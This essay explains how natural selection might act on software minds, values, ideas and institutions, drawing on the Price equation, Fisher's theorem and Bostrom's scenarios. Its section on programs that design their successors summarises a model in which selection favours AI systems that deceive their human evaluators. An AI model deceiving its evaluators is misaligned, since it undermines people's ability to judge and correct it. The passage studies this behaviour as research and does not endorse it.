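# Natural selection among patterns of mind and the long-term survival of values

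## What natural selection needs in order to act on minds

Natural selection is the process by which some types of thing become more common than others because they leave more successors. Biologists use it to explain animals' eyes and the spread of drug resistance in bacteria. Some writers also use it to forecast which minds and values will exist in the far future. They usually forecast that whatever copies and sustains itself best will come to make up most of what exists, whether or not it is conscious, happy or kind. Kindness is at risk because kind people give some of their resources to strangers, while less generous rivals can use theirs to make more of themselves.

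Brian Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, argues from physics that a process that tends to produce more of itself will continue until it fills the space open to it. Where space or energy is scarce, the variants that turn inputs into copies most effectively become the most numerous. People today seem to be an exception, since art, science and most social norms do little to help anyone leave descendants. Tomasik regards these as roughly "spandrels", by-products of traits that evolved for other reasons, and thinks that concern for the powerless will probably fade if populations again reach the limits of their resources. He does not claim to be certain of this, and he distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change because it is often easy to construct convincing ones for opposite conclusions.

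The forecast covers things as different as a mind running on a computer, a religion and a government. All of them are patterns, meaning that they keep a recognisable form while their material changes. But natural selection does not act on every pattern, and it acts on some much more strongly than on others.

### The conditions, and their spread beyond biology

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation). Different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), where fitness is the rate at which a type tends to leave successors in a given environment. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population will evolve.

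Lewontin's conditions for natural selection specify no mechanism of inheritance, and he wrote that cultural transmission would serve as well as genes. They don't require scarcity either. For minds, these omissions matter as much as the conditions themselves. In his example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and selection occurs if one divides faster. Suppose one strain doubles every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After ten hours, the ratio of the faster strain to the slower has grown about a thousandfold, though neither has taken anything from the other. Selection would therefore continue even in a rich future with room for everyone. The slower strain's share would shrink while its number grew, and its number would fall only if there were a shortage.

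The psychologist Donald Campbell applied the scheme to the theory of knowledge, holding that all genuine increases in knowledge come from "blind variation and selective retention", or trying things without foresight and keeping what works. *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of the book *Without Miracles*, quotes this claim and concedes that some statements of it come close to being true by definition. The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the name "universal Darwinism" in an essay for Bendall's *Evolution from molecules to men* (1983). According to a review of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dawkins made the bold claim that something like Lewontin's conditions suffice for evolution in any system, living or not, on Earth or elsewhere.

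Dawkins has since warned against careless use of the idea. In a 2008 newspaper article, quoted in the blog post *Richard Dawkins warns about Universal Darwinism* (2014), he objected to people applying a garbled version of natural selection to every field. He acknowledged that the "fittest" firms may survive in a market, but saw that as a reason to look closely before saying more.

### Lasting by copying and lasting by not breaking down

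Dawkins built his account of natural selection around the replicator, which he defined as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". Good replicators last a long time as a type, produce many copies and produce them accurately. The physical object need not last. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) points out, a gene loses half its substance each time a cell divides, but the information in its structure endures.

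Godfrey-Smith (2000) gives a more exact test in *The Replicator in Retrospect*. One thing is a replicate of another if the two are similar in the relevant respects and the earlier one helped cause the later one in a way that explains the similarity. A page copied on a photocopier counts as a replicator under this test, even though the machine does the copying. A mind could likewise be a replicator without wanting to be copied, if somebody else found it worth copying.

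Accurate copying helps selection but isn't necessary for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which a parent of size 0.75 has three offspring and a parent of size 1 has four. The offspring resemble their own parent only slightly more than the other one, with the first parent's offspring averaging 0.85 and the second's 0.9. Neither type has replicated itself faithfully, yet the average size in the population rises from 0.875 to about 0.879. Weak heredity slows selection but doesn't stop it. The Price equation, a general formula for change in a population, describes this relation exactly.

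Things can also last simply by not breaking down. In a collection of objects that decay at different rates and never reproduce, the durable kinds make up a growing share of what is left. This is selection of a sort, and Dawkins called the survival of the fittest a special case of the "survival of the stable". But nothing replaces the objects that decay, so the collection dwindles towards zero and never produces anything better than what it started with. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, compares this kind of filtering to gravel falling through a stack of ever finer sieves, where the last sieve alone would have given the same result.

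Building something new requires small gains that accumulate. Arthur illustrates this with a lock of 23 lettered wheels and a single target phrase. Spinning every wheel at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to hit the phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes. Reproduction is one way to keep the gains, but Arthur argues that a single thing that never reproduces can keep them too. Its features must vary at random, some of its states must last longer than others, and the variation must be slow enough not to undo the gains. One of his examples is Pando, a grove of quaking aspen that has spread from one root system for thousands of years.

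Under these conditions, a solitary mind that kept rewriting itself would end up with whichever states resist revision, whereas the right letters in the lock stay because the modeller fixes them in place. A conviction can be hard to dislodge without being true, good, or useful for gathering resources. This result differs from the usual forecast, which concerns rivals and their rates of growth.

However, a population whose members survive without reproducing might not stay that way. Bourrat's *From Survivors to Replicators* (2014) describes computer models whose populations start with neither reproduction nor heredity. When mutations could introduce them, both evolved. By the same logic, a society of very long-lived minds that never copied themselves would be stable only as long as none of them began to.

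### Five kinds of pattern

If a mind ran as software, copying it would carry over its whole state, including memories and goals, with almost no error. A human parent, by contrast, passes on half of their genes and nothing learned. Software minds would compete for hardware, energy and whatever work paid for both. Passing through a computer would not break the line of descent. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book with his replies, includes a thought experiment in which a couple have their genomes sequenced, a program shuffles the two sequences into a new one, and a laboratory builds the DNA and places it in an egg. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and Godfrey-Smith agree that the child is the couple's offspring, though they disagree about whether this shows that inheritance is a transfer of information.

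Natural selection cannot act on differences between perfect copies of a mind until they learn different things or somebody edits them. It is also unclear how to count them. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, describes a long dispute among botanists over plants such as the aspen, whose thousands of trunks can share one root system. Some botanists call each new trunk an offspring, while others call it the growth of a single individual. A thousand copies of one mind look like growth if they work to a common plan, but like a population if they become different and start bidding against one another for computer time.

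A value that many minds hold passes from person to person as a disposition to care about something or to act in a certain way. Children and adults pick it up from what *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* calls "cultural parents", who may not be related to them. The value is copied less exactly than software is, and it competes with other values that could guide the same people. It can succeed because its holders leave more successors or because people who held a different value adopt it. A value that does well by one of these routes can do badly by the other. Tomasik contrasts Catholicism, which forbids birth control, with the Shakers, who forbade procreation and so had to rely on recruitment to survive.

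Ideas, which Dawkins called memes when they spread by imitation, compete for attention and memory. They can spread among people who do not believe them, as rumours and catchy slogans do. Tomasik observes that ideas adapt to human brains, so people's tastes, pleasures and wish for accurate beliefs make up the environment that determines which ideas are fit. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) argue in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* that each mind partly rebuilds what it receives, so readers do not copy the ideas in a text exactly, even when the printed text itself is an exact copy.

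The character of an AI system, meaning the stable manner and priorities that a developer trains into it, is inherited in two ways. Every running instance of a model has the same trained parameters, so copying within a model is exact. Between a model and its successor, the character is passed on through training data, written guidelines and the developer's judgement, and much can change. Characters compete for users and for the developer's decision to keep them, so the process resembles domestication at least as much as evolution in the wild. Godfrey-Smith uses the term "scaffolded reproducers" for things that reproduce only through the machinery of something else, such as viruses, and an AI character would fit this category.

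Institutions are the hardest case. Rules and offices do pass from one institution to another, as when a firm opens a branch or a new state borrows an older state's constitution, but they seldom pass intact. Godfrey-Smith asks whether a buffalo herd that grows and then splits has reproduced, or whether only the buffalo have, and the same question applies to a company that divides in two. New institutions also tend to borrow from several models at once. Doolittle, in *Darwinizing Gaia*, similarly objects to treating the Earth's whole living system as a product of natural selection because it has "too many parents" to satisfy Lewontin's conditions. Institutions do compete for members, money and territory, but they are few, and an old one may have lasted more by avoiding collapse than by leaving descendants.

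### When levels conflict

These patterns are nested, ideas in minds and minds in institutions, and what spreads well at one level can do damage at the next. Lewontin collected biological examples of this. In the mould *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle multiplies inside the cell by suppressing the normal kind, but a mould with only the mutant dies, so the two persist in a mixture. Some genes in house mice have effects at three levels. They get into more than half of the successful sperm of males with one copy, they kill or sterilise animals that inherit two, and a sterilising gene can wipe out a small population if every animal comes to carry two copies.

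Selection at a higher level does not always restrain selection at a lower one. In another mould, *Neurospora*, Lewontin reports that abnormal mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, take over. Such takeovers can be quick. In one plant, pollen with a certain gene fertilises 2.7 times as many ovules as pollen with the alternative. Unopposed, that advantage would cut the alternative's frequency tenfold in 2.3 generations. Lewontin concluded that biologists should expect to find this kind of selection only where something at a higher level opposes it, because elsewhere the favoured variant has already taken over.

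For minds, then, the claim that "the best copier wins" must specify which copier and over what period. An idea can spread through a community and ruin it. A department can outgrow the others in a firm until the firm fails. Bodies have largely dealt with the equivalent problem among their cells, which descend from free-living competitors but now have little scope to compete, except in cancer. Godfrey-Smith calls this loss of scope to compete "de-Darwinizing".

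### More and less Darwinian

The word implies that being Darwinian is a matter of degree, which is the central idea of Godfrey-Smith's book. He places each population in a space with several dimensions instead of asking whether it meets the conditions. "Paradigm" cases, which any biologist would recognise as evolution by natural selection, lie in one corner, with marginal cases further out. Five of the dimensions bear directly on selection.

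| Dimension | What it measures | Effect of a low value |
|---|---|---|
| H | Fidelity of heredity | Copying errors destroy improvements faster than selection can accumulate them |
| V | Abundance of variation | Selection has little to work on |
| α | How far one individual's reproductive success affects another's | Types can multiply side by side without displacing each other |
| C | Smoothness of the fitness landscape: whether small changes in a thing make only small changes in its fitness | Populations get stuck on poor arrangements |
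| S | How far differences in success depend on a thing's own features | Luck and circumstance decide, and the population drifts |

Three more concern reproduction: whether each new individual starts from a narrow bottleneck such as a single cell (B), whether some parts specialise in reproducing (G), and how closely the parts work together (I). Humans score high on all three, and buffalo herds score low.

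Software minds that differed from one another and had to earn their own running costs would lie near the paradigm corner on H, V, α and S, so the forecast would apply best to them. Their position on C is unknown, because a small edit to a program can change its behaviour slightly or break the program.

Human culture lies further out, for reasons that a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews draws from the book. A song may succeed because a record company promotes it, in which case its success has a low S. Godfrey-Smith infers that Darwinian models of culture apply less well as power becomes more unequal. An AI character's success also has a low S if it reaches a billion people because its developer owns the phone's operating system. Heredity also weakens when people draw on many sources and think hard about them, because the resulting view has no identifiable parent. Values reached this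 way can still change a great deal over the centuries, but differences in copying rates would explain little of the change.

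## What the mathematics of selection predicts

In a population that meets Lewontin's conditions, a tiny difference in growth rate can determine which group eventually makes up almost all of it. Suppose two groups start at equal size, and one grows by 2.0% per period and the other by 1.9%. Each period multiplies the ratio of the faster group's size to the slower group's by 1.02/1.019, or about 1.001. The faster group is about 2.7 times as large as the slower one after 1,000 periods and about 18,000 times as large after 10,000.

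A type's starting size matters little. One member of the faster type would have as many descendants as a million members of the slower type after about 14,000 periods. If a period is a human generation of 25 years, that takes about 350,000 years. If a period is a day, which is conceivable for minds that run as software, it takes less than 39 years.

The advantage has to be steady, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* compares an organism that has two offspring every year with one that alternates between one and three. Both average two, but growth compounds, so over ten generations the steady type increases 1,024-fold (2¹⁰) and the other 243-fold (3⁵). (The entry gives 512 for the steady type, which is only nine doublings.) Long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, which a bad year lowers more than an equally good year raises it. A type that grows slightly faster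 in most periods can still lose if it occasionally does very badly.

### Dying out and holding a shrinking share

During the first 1,000 periods of the example, the slower group still grows about 150-million-fold, so it is odd to say that it has lost. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) distinguishes two ways in which "eudaemonic" agents, which keep consciousness and pastimes that they enjoy for their own sake, could be "outcompeted". They might gradually lose their resources to rivals until they become extinct. Or they might live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while they make up an ever smaller fraction of all agents and own an ever smaller fraction of the world's wealth.

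As with Lewontin's bacteria, the slower group's shrinking share leads to extinction only if something else intervenes, such as theft or a shortage. If the two groups shared a fixed billion places, and the limit held both back in the same proportion, the slower group would fall from 500 million members to about 55,000 after 10,000 periods, and to less than one after about 21,000.

Bostrom thinks such a limit is likely, since even expansion at the speed of light adds resources more slowly than an unrestrained population grows. He also doubts that eudaemonic agents could protect their property forever. Even if they could, he would consider their shrinking share a disaster, because their rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that might have served better purposes. Whether it would be a disaster depends on what would otherwise have happened to those resources. Bostrom accepts that rivals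 who reduced the eudaemonic agents' share could be beneficial on balance if they increased the total number of such agents. For someone who cares about how many good lives there are, that number therefore matters more than the share.

### The Price equation

So far the examples have assumed that successors always resemble their predecessors. The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, removes that assumption. Let *z* be any measurable feature, *w* the fitness of the individual that has it and *W* the average fitness of the population. Then:

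change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*W*

In the first part, the selection term, Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the feature tend to leave more successors. In the second part, the transmission term, Δ*z* is the difference in the feature between an individual and the average of its successors, and E is the average over the population. Multiplying by *w* gives more weight to individuals with many successors. As *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) points out, a parent's errors in transmission hardly matter if it reproduces little.

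For example, suppose half of a population holds some value. Holders have fitness 1.2 and everyone else has fitness 1.0, so average fitness, *W*, is 1.1. Give holders a *z* of 1 and the rest a *z* of 0, so that average *z* is the share of holders. The covariance between fitness and *z* is 0.05, and dividing it by *W* gives about 0.045. If every successor keeps its predecessor's value, the share of holders therefore rises from 50% to 54.5%.

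Now suppose that 10% of the holders' successors drop the value. Δ*z* is −0.1 for holders and 0 for non-holders, so the transmission term is −0.06/1.1, a loss of 5.5 percentage points. The share falls to 49.1%, although holders still have 20% more successors than non-holders.

If the same rates continue, the share keeps falling until it reaches 40%, where the two terms cancel. A larger leak can eliminate the value. Holders leave 1.2 successors for every one that a non-holder leaves, so if nobody else takes up the value, it lasts only if at least 1/1.2 of those successors, or 83%, keep it.

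Small advantages are even more fragile. In the opening example, the faster group would lose its whole lead if 0.1% of its members switched to the other group each period. A forecast that relies on tiny differences compounding over thousands of generations therefore holds only if values are passed on with an error rate smaller than those differences. Otherwise the long-run outcome depends mostly on which way people's values tend to change. *Qualia & Natural Selection (2025)*, which applies the equation to consciousness, states the general condition that what selection favours is no longer stable when the transmission term is much larger than the selection term.

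Exact copying of software might not solve this because, as Bostrom notes, minds also change as they learn, mature and install new abilities. If eudaemonic agents sometimes develop other preferences, or have offspring that do, their type lasts only if at least as many agents change in the opposite direction.

The biologist Steven Frank's *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) explains that the individuals in the equation can themselves be groups, in which case each group's Δ*z* can be split again into selection and transmission within it. Take two communities of 100 people, one with 80 generous members and the other with 20. In the generous community, generous people have fitness 1.3 and the rest 1.4. In the other community, the figures are 1.0 and 1.1. After one generation, the generous share has fallen in both communities, to 78.8% and 18.5%, but has risen overall from 50% to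 51.7% because the generous community grew faster. The gain would not last if these four rates stayed fixed, because the less generous members of the generous community multiply fastest.

Frank calls the equation a "mathematical tautology", meaning that it is true of any two populations that can be linked as ancestors and descendants. Critics such as Martin Nowak have used the same phrase as a complaint. Frank replies that much of mathematics consists of useful ways to rewrite the same thing, but he agrees about the equation's limits. It describes only one step. To calculate the next, a forecaster has to supply the next generation's fitnesses and transmission rates. The transmission term includes everything apart from selection, even lightning strikes and new sources of food. The 40% figure above assumes that the rates stay the same, and that assumption does not follow from the equation.

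The standard equation also does not allow for successors without predecessors. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith extended it to include them, and Frank gives a newly invented idea as an example. If a fraction *p* of the new population has no ancestors in the old one, the usual terms are weighted by 1 − *p*, and the rest of the change depends on the newcomers' average. This fraction may be large for values that people reach by thinking.

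### Why average fitness need not rise

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. A simple version follows from the Price equation if the feature *z* is fitness. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so the selection term becomes Var(*w*)/*W*, which is never negative. If successors have the same fitness as their predecessors, the transmission term is zero and average fitness cannot fall. It stops rising when every survivor is as fit as the best type present at the start.

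In the example where holders have 20% more successors, the variance in fitness is 0.01, and average fitness rises from 1.1 to 1.109. If 10% of the holders' successors drop the value, average fitness instead falls from 1.1 to 1.098. Imperfect copying has this effect whenever the errors mostly reduce fitness, as most genetic mutations do.

Fisher did not think that average fitness always rises. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, draws attention to a neglected equation that Fisher gave ten pages after the theorem:

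rate of change of *M* = *W* − *D* − *M*/*C*

Here *M* is average fitness, and *W* now stands for the additive genetic variance in fitness, roughly the part of the variation that offspring reliably inherit. This is the only term due to selection. *D* is the rate at which the environment gets worse for the population, and *M*/*C*, with *C* a constant, represents the effect of crowding. A population can adapt continuously without becoming fitter if conditions deteriorate as quickly as it improves.

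In Grafen's model, a population evolves toward an ideal that moves at a steady speed, and eventually follows it at a fixed distance. More mutation shortens this distance by supplying variation for selection to act on, but it also lowers fitness by scattering individuals around the average. A population of identical software minds that copied themselves perfectly would therefore fall further and further behind in a changing world unless it had some other source of variation, such as deliberate redesign.

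Competition within a population can also lower its average fitness. Suppose everyone cooperates and has fitness 1.3. A lone defector exploiting them has fitness 1.5, but in a population of defectors everyone has fitness 1.1. Defectors always do better than the remaining cooperators, so they take over, and the average falls from 1.3 to 1.1. *How frequency-dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* credits the geneticist Sewall Wright with recognising that selection can lower average fitness when a type's success depends on how common it is. *The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness* gives the Prisoner's Dilemma as an example and cites a virus that infects bacteria as a real case.

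### Why a lower peak can win

Biologists picture all possible designs as a landscape in which similar designs lie close together and height represents fitness. When copying is imperfect, the peak a population ends up on depends on the width of the peaks as well as their height.

Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, show why with a model of two types. One is a single perfect sequence of 20 symbols that replicates at rate 10. The other comprises all imperfect sequences, which replicate at rate 2. Mistakes in copying the perfect sequence produce imperfect ones, while imperfect sequences produce more imperfect ones. Selection favours the type with the higher effective fitness, which is the replication rate times the chance that a copy is of the same type. If each symbol copies correctly with probability *q*, the perfect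 sequence has an effective fitness of 10 × *q*²⁰, which drops below 2 once *q* is less than about 0.923. Beyond that point, which biologists call the error threshold, the population loses the perfect sequence even though that sequence replicates five times as fast as the others. Selection still operates beyond the threshold, as Tejero and colleagues stress, but it favours the type that mistakes harm least.

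The same reasoning applies to two separate peaks, and biologists call the result "survival of the flattest". *Survival of the flattest in the quasispecies model* credits its discovery to Wilke and colleagues (2001) and proves that it can occur, and experiments with viruses have produced it. For a smooth, bell-shaped peak, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives the population's long-run growth per generation as:

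height × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(*d*/2)

In this formula, ν is the square of the ratio of the typical mutation's size to the peak's width, and *d* is the number of independent ways in which designs can vary. Suppose one peak has height 3 and is five times as wide as a typical mutation, and another has height 2 and is ten times as wide. If designs vary in two ways, the high peak wins, with growth of 2.46 against 1.81. If they vary in ten ways, the low peak wins, with growth of 1.21 against 1.11, because a copy then has more ways to go wrong, and this reduces growth more on the narrow peak.

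A strict creed could be like the narrow peak. It might give its followers a great advantage when they practise it exactly and none when they get a detail wrong, in which case a looser creed could outlast it among careless teachers. Breadth gives no advantage if copying is exact. *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) finds that only height matters when there is no mutation, but that with enough mutation a population on a very high, steep peak can die out. *Robustness and epistasis in mutation-selection models* (2009) finds another limit on the advantage of breadth. When sequences are long enough, a rising mutation rate scatters the population from the high peak across the whole landscape, and few members ever settle on the broad peak.

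### Programs that design their successors

All of these models treat variation as small and random. Harris argues that they will fit AI systems badly once those systems design their own replacements, because one round of redesign could produce a system that has little in common with its predecessor. In his model, from April 2026, every possible program has a place on an infinite tree. Each program proposes successors with fixed probabilities that depend only on the program. Humans decide how much computing power those successors receive, and that amount is the program's fitness. No line of programs ever returns to an earlier design.

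Success in this model depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent. If one unit of a program has a total quantity *Z* of descendants after *s* generations, the exponent is the value that *Z*^(1/*s*) approaches as *s* grows, which is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation. For example, if program A has fitness 3 but all its later descendants have fitness 1.1, while program B has fitness 1 and its descendants have 1.2, A's lineage is well ahead at first, but B's overtakes it after 14 generations and the gap keeps growing. A family of programs takes over whenever its lineage exponent is reliably higher than that of everything else.

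The exponent can fall from a program to its descendants but can't rise, because a program's own exponent already reflects the best line that leads from it. In one of Harris's examples, every program has two possible successors, one fitter than itself and one less fit, and the size of the step halves each time. The first program has fitness 1. If a lineage steps down to 0.5, its fitness can never rise above 1, whereas a lineage that steps up to 1.5 can approach 2. A single bad design choice therefore dooms a lineage, though the lineage may leave many descendants before it fades.

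Fitness need not rise over time in this model. In a tree with a single branch, each program designs only one successor. If each successor is less fit than the last, the population's fitness falls and can approach zero, because there are no alternatives for selection to favor.

Harris therefore adds a condition called η-locking. Every program must have at least some fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and makes only locked copies. If fitness also has a ceiling, average fitness climbs to that ceiling and almost all programs end up close to it. This happens because a locked copy of a very fit program multiplies at its full rate forever, while an equally fit program that still redesigns itself loses a share η of its successors to the locked group in every generation, so the unlocked remainder grows more slowly. In effect, locking restores the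 exact heredity that Fisher's theorem requires. It also means that nearly all programs in the distant future would no longer redesign themselves.

A weaker condition, that each program has a probability of at least η of producing a successor as fit as itself, does not achieve this. Fitness can then fluctuate forever, though its long-run geometric mean can't fall below η times the ceiling. Without a ceiling, even locking can fail, because each new record-breaking program can swamp all the earlier locked copies and produce many useless successors.

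Harris then considers what this would mean for people, assuming that a program's usefulness to humans is related to its fitness but not fixed by it. Given locking and a ceiling, if expected usefulness is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, average usefulness approaches the level typical of the fittest programs. That level could be low, because the theorem doesn't imply that the fittest programs are the most useful. If a single bad program could cause unlimited harm, the expected outcome could be catastrophic even when almost the whole population is at maximum fitness.

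Harris's result on deception assumes that a program's fitness is the sum of one part from real ability and another from deceiving its human evaluators, and that programs pass on the two traits independently. If ability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 2, total fitness can approach 12 only if both parts approach their limits. Even a small reward for deception is therefore enough to produce as much deception as the programs can reach. The result also assumes that the two traits do not conflict. If deceptive programs were worse at designing capable successors, the population might never reach both limits together. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs would then gain nothing by fooling people, though they might still learn to score well without doing what the test is meant to measure.

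Harris lists large omissions from the model. The programs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to one another's strategies. They can't adjust their designs to what people do, and people don't react to them. Two lines of programs can't merge their code or reuse parts of an older system, although software developers do this all the time. The model also leaves out luck. It tracks averages, so a promising lineage can't die out by accident while it is still small. The theorems describe what happens as the number of generations grows without limit, and they don't predict when deception or anything else would become common.

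### Is "the fittest survive" an empty claim?

An old objection to this whole approach is that it is circular. If "the fittest" just means those that leave the most successors, then "the fittest survive" is true by definition and predicts nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that biologists have often invited this objection by defining fitness this way.

Most philosophers of biology reply that fitness is a tendency, like fragility. A fragile glass may never break, and a fit organism may be struck by lightning before it breeds. On this view, the claim that fitter things probably leave more descendants links a cause to its likely effect, and it can be wrong in a particular case. For instance, a biologist can time how fast each of Lewontin's two bacterial strains divides on its own, then predict what will happen when they grow together.

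The tendency is harder to define exactly, because the expected number of offspring is an inadequate measure, as the example of the steady and alternating types showed. Pence and Ramsey (2013) propose a measure that covers all of an individual's possible lines of descent over an unlimited future. They take the logarithm of each line's size, average the logarithms weighted by each line's probability, and divide by the number of generations. An organism that always has one offspring then counts as fitter than one with an equal chance of none or two. Both have one on average, but the second organism's line is almost certain to end eventually.

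Even with a good definition of fitness, biologists still need a way to measure it. Suppose past counts suggest that two types should leave offspring in a ratio of 7 to 3, but in the next generation they leave equal numbers. Either the difference is due to chance or the estimate was wrong. More past counts can't settle which, because chance may have affected those too. The encyclopedia concludes that biologists need some way to assess fitness without counting descendants, such as evidence of how well an organism's features deal with the problems its environment poses.

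Forecasts about the far future can meet this standard if they name a feature, describe an environment and explain why the feature would raise or lower growth there. One example is "Minds that spend a tenth of their income on leisure will multiply more slowly than otherwise identical minds that spend it on copies." This could be tested in a simulated economy, and would prove false if rest made minds productive enough to offset the expense. "Whatever is best at spreading will prevail" does not meet the standard, because it would fit the outcome whichever kinds of mind prevailed.

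The environment is the hardest part to predict. Bostrom points out that laws, institutions and other people's attitudes partly determine which types are fit, and nobody knows what those will be in 10,000 years. Rivals also adapt to one another, so a strategy that succeeds today may fail once others learn to counter it. Researchers also disagree about how to measure fitness. The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed measuring it by control of energy, and the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard by a lineage's chance of persisting. A single mind that controlled a star's energy for a billion years without copying itself would be very fit by either measure, but would have zero fitness by a count of offspring.

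## Would selection preserve conscious experience?

None of the proposed measures of fitness takes account of whether a mind is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that mind. Natural selection would therefore preserve consciousness only if consciousness, or something that always comes with it, helped minds last or multiply. Consciousness may well have helped animals in this way, but it is much less clear whether it would help minds that people or programs can redesign.

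### Why the past is a poor guide

Life on Earth began without consciousness and now includes creatures that think, talk and enjoy themselves. Optimists see this record as good reason to expect the trend to continue. Bostrom calls their view "Panglossian", after Voltaire's incurable optimist Dr Pangloss. He thinks the evidence supports agnosticism, not a prediction of disaster, and he has two objections to the optimists.

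The evolutionary progress that led to humans may have been luck. Even if life dies out before producing observers on 99.9% of the planets where it begins, every observer will look back on an unbroken run of success, so the run doesn't show that success was likely. Bostrom thinks only a close study of evolutionary history could get around this problem. Such a study could look for traits that evolved more than once. Octopuses and mammals evolved complex brains separately, so if both are conscious, consciousness probably arose at least twice. Humans would be here whether or not octopuses had evolved, so our existence doesn't explain the second origin. Two separate origins would suggest that consciousness arises easily in animals with large nervous systems, but not that it arises easily in software.

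Bostrom's other objection is that even an inevitable trend can end. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, illustrates this with fish in Forethought's interview *Consciousness and Competition* (2025). If small fish give rise to middle-sized fish, which then give rise to big fish that eat the middle-sized ones, a middle-sized fish can be glad that the process produced it and still have good reason to stop it there.

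### How consciousness or enjoyment could disappear

In Bostrom's scenario of the "Mindless Outsourcers", people can "upload" themselves by having their brains scanned in detail and their minds run as software. Some uploads make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to separate a mind's faculties into modules and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. An upload can buy time on an arithmetic module, hire a language module to phrase its thoughts, and leave its personal decisions to an executive module that scans its goals and manages its assets. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves get less done for the same money, and over time they lose out to uploads that outsource more.

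The result could be an economy that is richer and cleverer than today's but contains no conscious beings. Bostrom objects to this because nobody would benefit from the wealth. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans in itself, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

For this to happen, mental faculties must be more useful separately than combined in one mind. Selection discards parts whose benefits no longer justify the resources they use, as it did with most of the RNA in the biologist Sol Spiegelman's test tubes. But Bostrom grants that a mathematics module might work well only with language and executive modules made to fit it, in which case the most efficient unit could be about the size of a human mind. He sees no strong reason to expect this. Human minds evolved under the limits of neurons, but software can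 copy modules at will and send large amounts of data between them.

Bostrom's argument also requires that experience vanish when minds are split into separate modules, and he relies on comparisons to support this. Most people do not think that a company is conscious over and above its staff, or that a surgeon harms anyone by removing a diseased module from a brain. However, an executive module that inspects a client's goals, compares plans and chooses between them does much of what a whole mind does. If modules that do this sort of work are conscious, outsourcing would concentrate consciousness in them without ending it.

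In Bostrom's other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds remain conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. Humour, love, games, art and friendship came from dispositions that helped people's ancestors reproduce, but in future the fittest minds might be those that do only intense, repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Population growth could force them to. Average income has risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population, since people want few children and take years to raise them. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and the copies would have no childhood. If the number of uploads doubled every day, it would grow about a billionfold in 30 days. Even if the economy grew tenfold in the same month, average income would fall to about a hundred-millionth of its starting level.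 In practice, copying would slow long before that, once an upload's income barely covered the cost of its computing power. An upload that took an hour off could not then pay for the computing power it used in that hour.

Selection for hard work might eliminate leisure, but it does not settle how the work would feel, because it could favour uploads that love their jobs as easily as uploads that merely endure them.

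### Could display save art and play?

Animals and people also do many things that have no direct use, and biologists explain some of these as signals that are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry an enormous tail, so the tail is good evidence of health. Music, jokes and perhaps even consciousness might survive because they too are evidence of other qualities.

Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. First, many displays in nature attract mates, which uploads would not need. Second, advanced minds might have more efficient ways to prove their worth. Lenders already trust bank statements more than Rolex watches, and an auditor could inspect an upload directly. Third, even if extravagant displays persist, they may have no value in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying vast amounts of wealth, and some young men prove their courage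 in gang fights.

The point about mates is the weakest, because displays also win allies and prestige, as in Bostrom's example of landing people on the Moon. The point about auditors is stronger, but it assumes that minds would let auditors inspect them. A mind that feared the theft of its code might prefer to prove its ability from a distance by composing something difficult.

### Pure replicators

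In *The Universal Plot* (2017), Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute treats the survival of good experience as a question of which machinery minds choose to use. He defines a pure replicator as an intelligence "indifferent towards the valence of its conscious states and those of others", where valence is how good or bad an experience feels. A pure replicator puts everything into surviving and reproducing, even if this means continuous suffering for itself or others. Gómez-Emilsson thinks that genes are presumably pure replicators and that humans are not.

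He lists seven background assumptions, which he says support one another and cannot be derived singly from current ways of thinking:

- Consciousness realism: experiences are as real a part of the world as the mass of an electron.
- Qualia formalism: mathematics can in principle describe experiences in terms of quantities.
- Valence structuralism: how good an experience feels depends on its structure.
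- The pleasure principle: people act to feel better or less bad, even when they think they have other reasons.
- Physicalism: the equations of physics fully describe what causes what.
- Open individualism: everyone is, in some sense, one consciousness.
- Universal Darwinism: natural selection works at every level of organisation.

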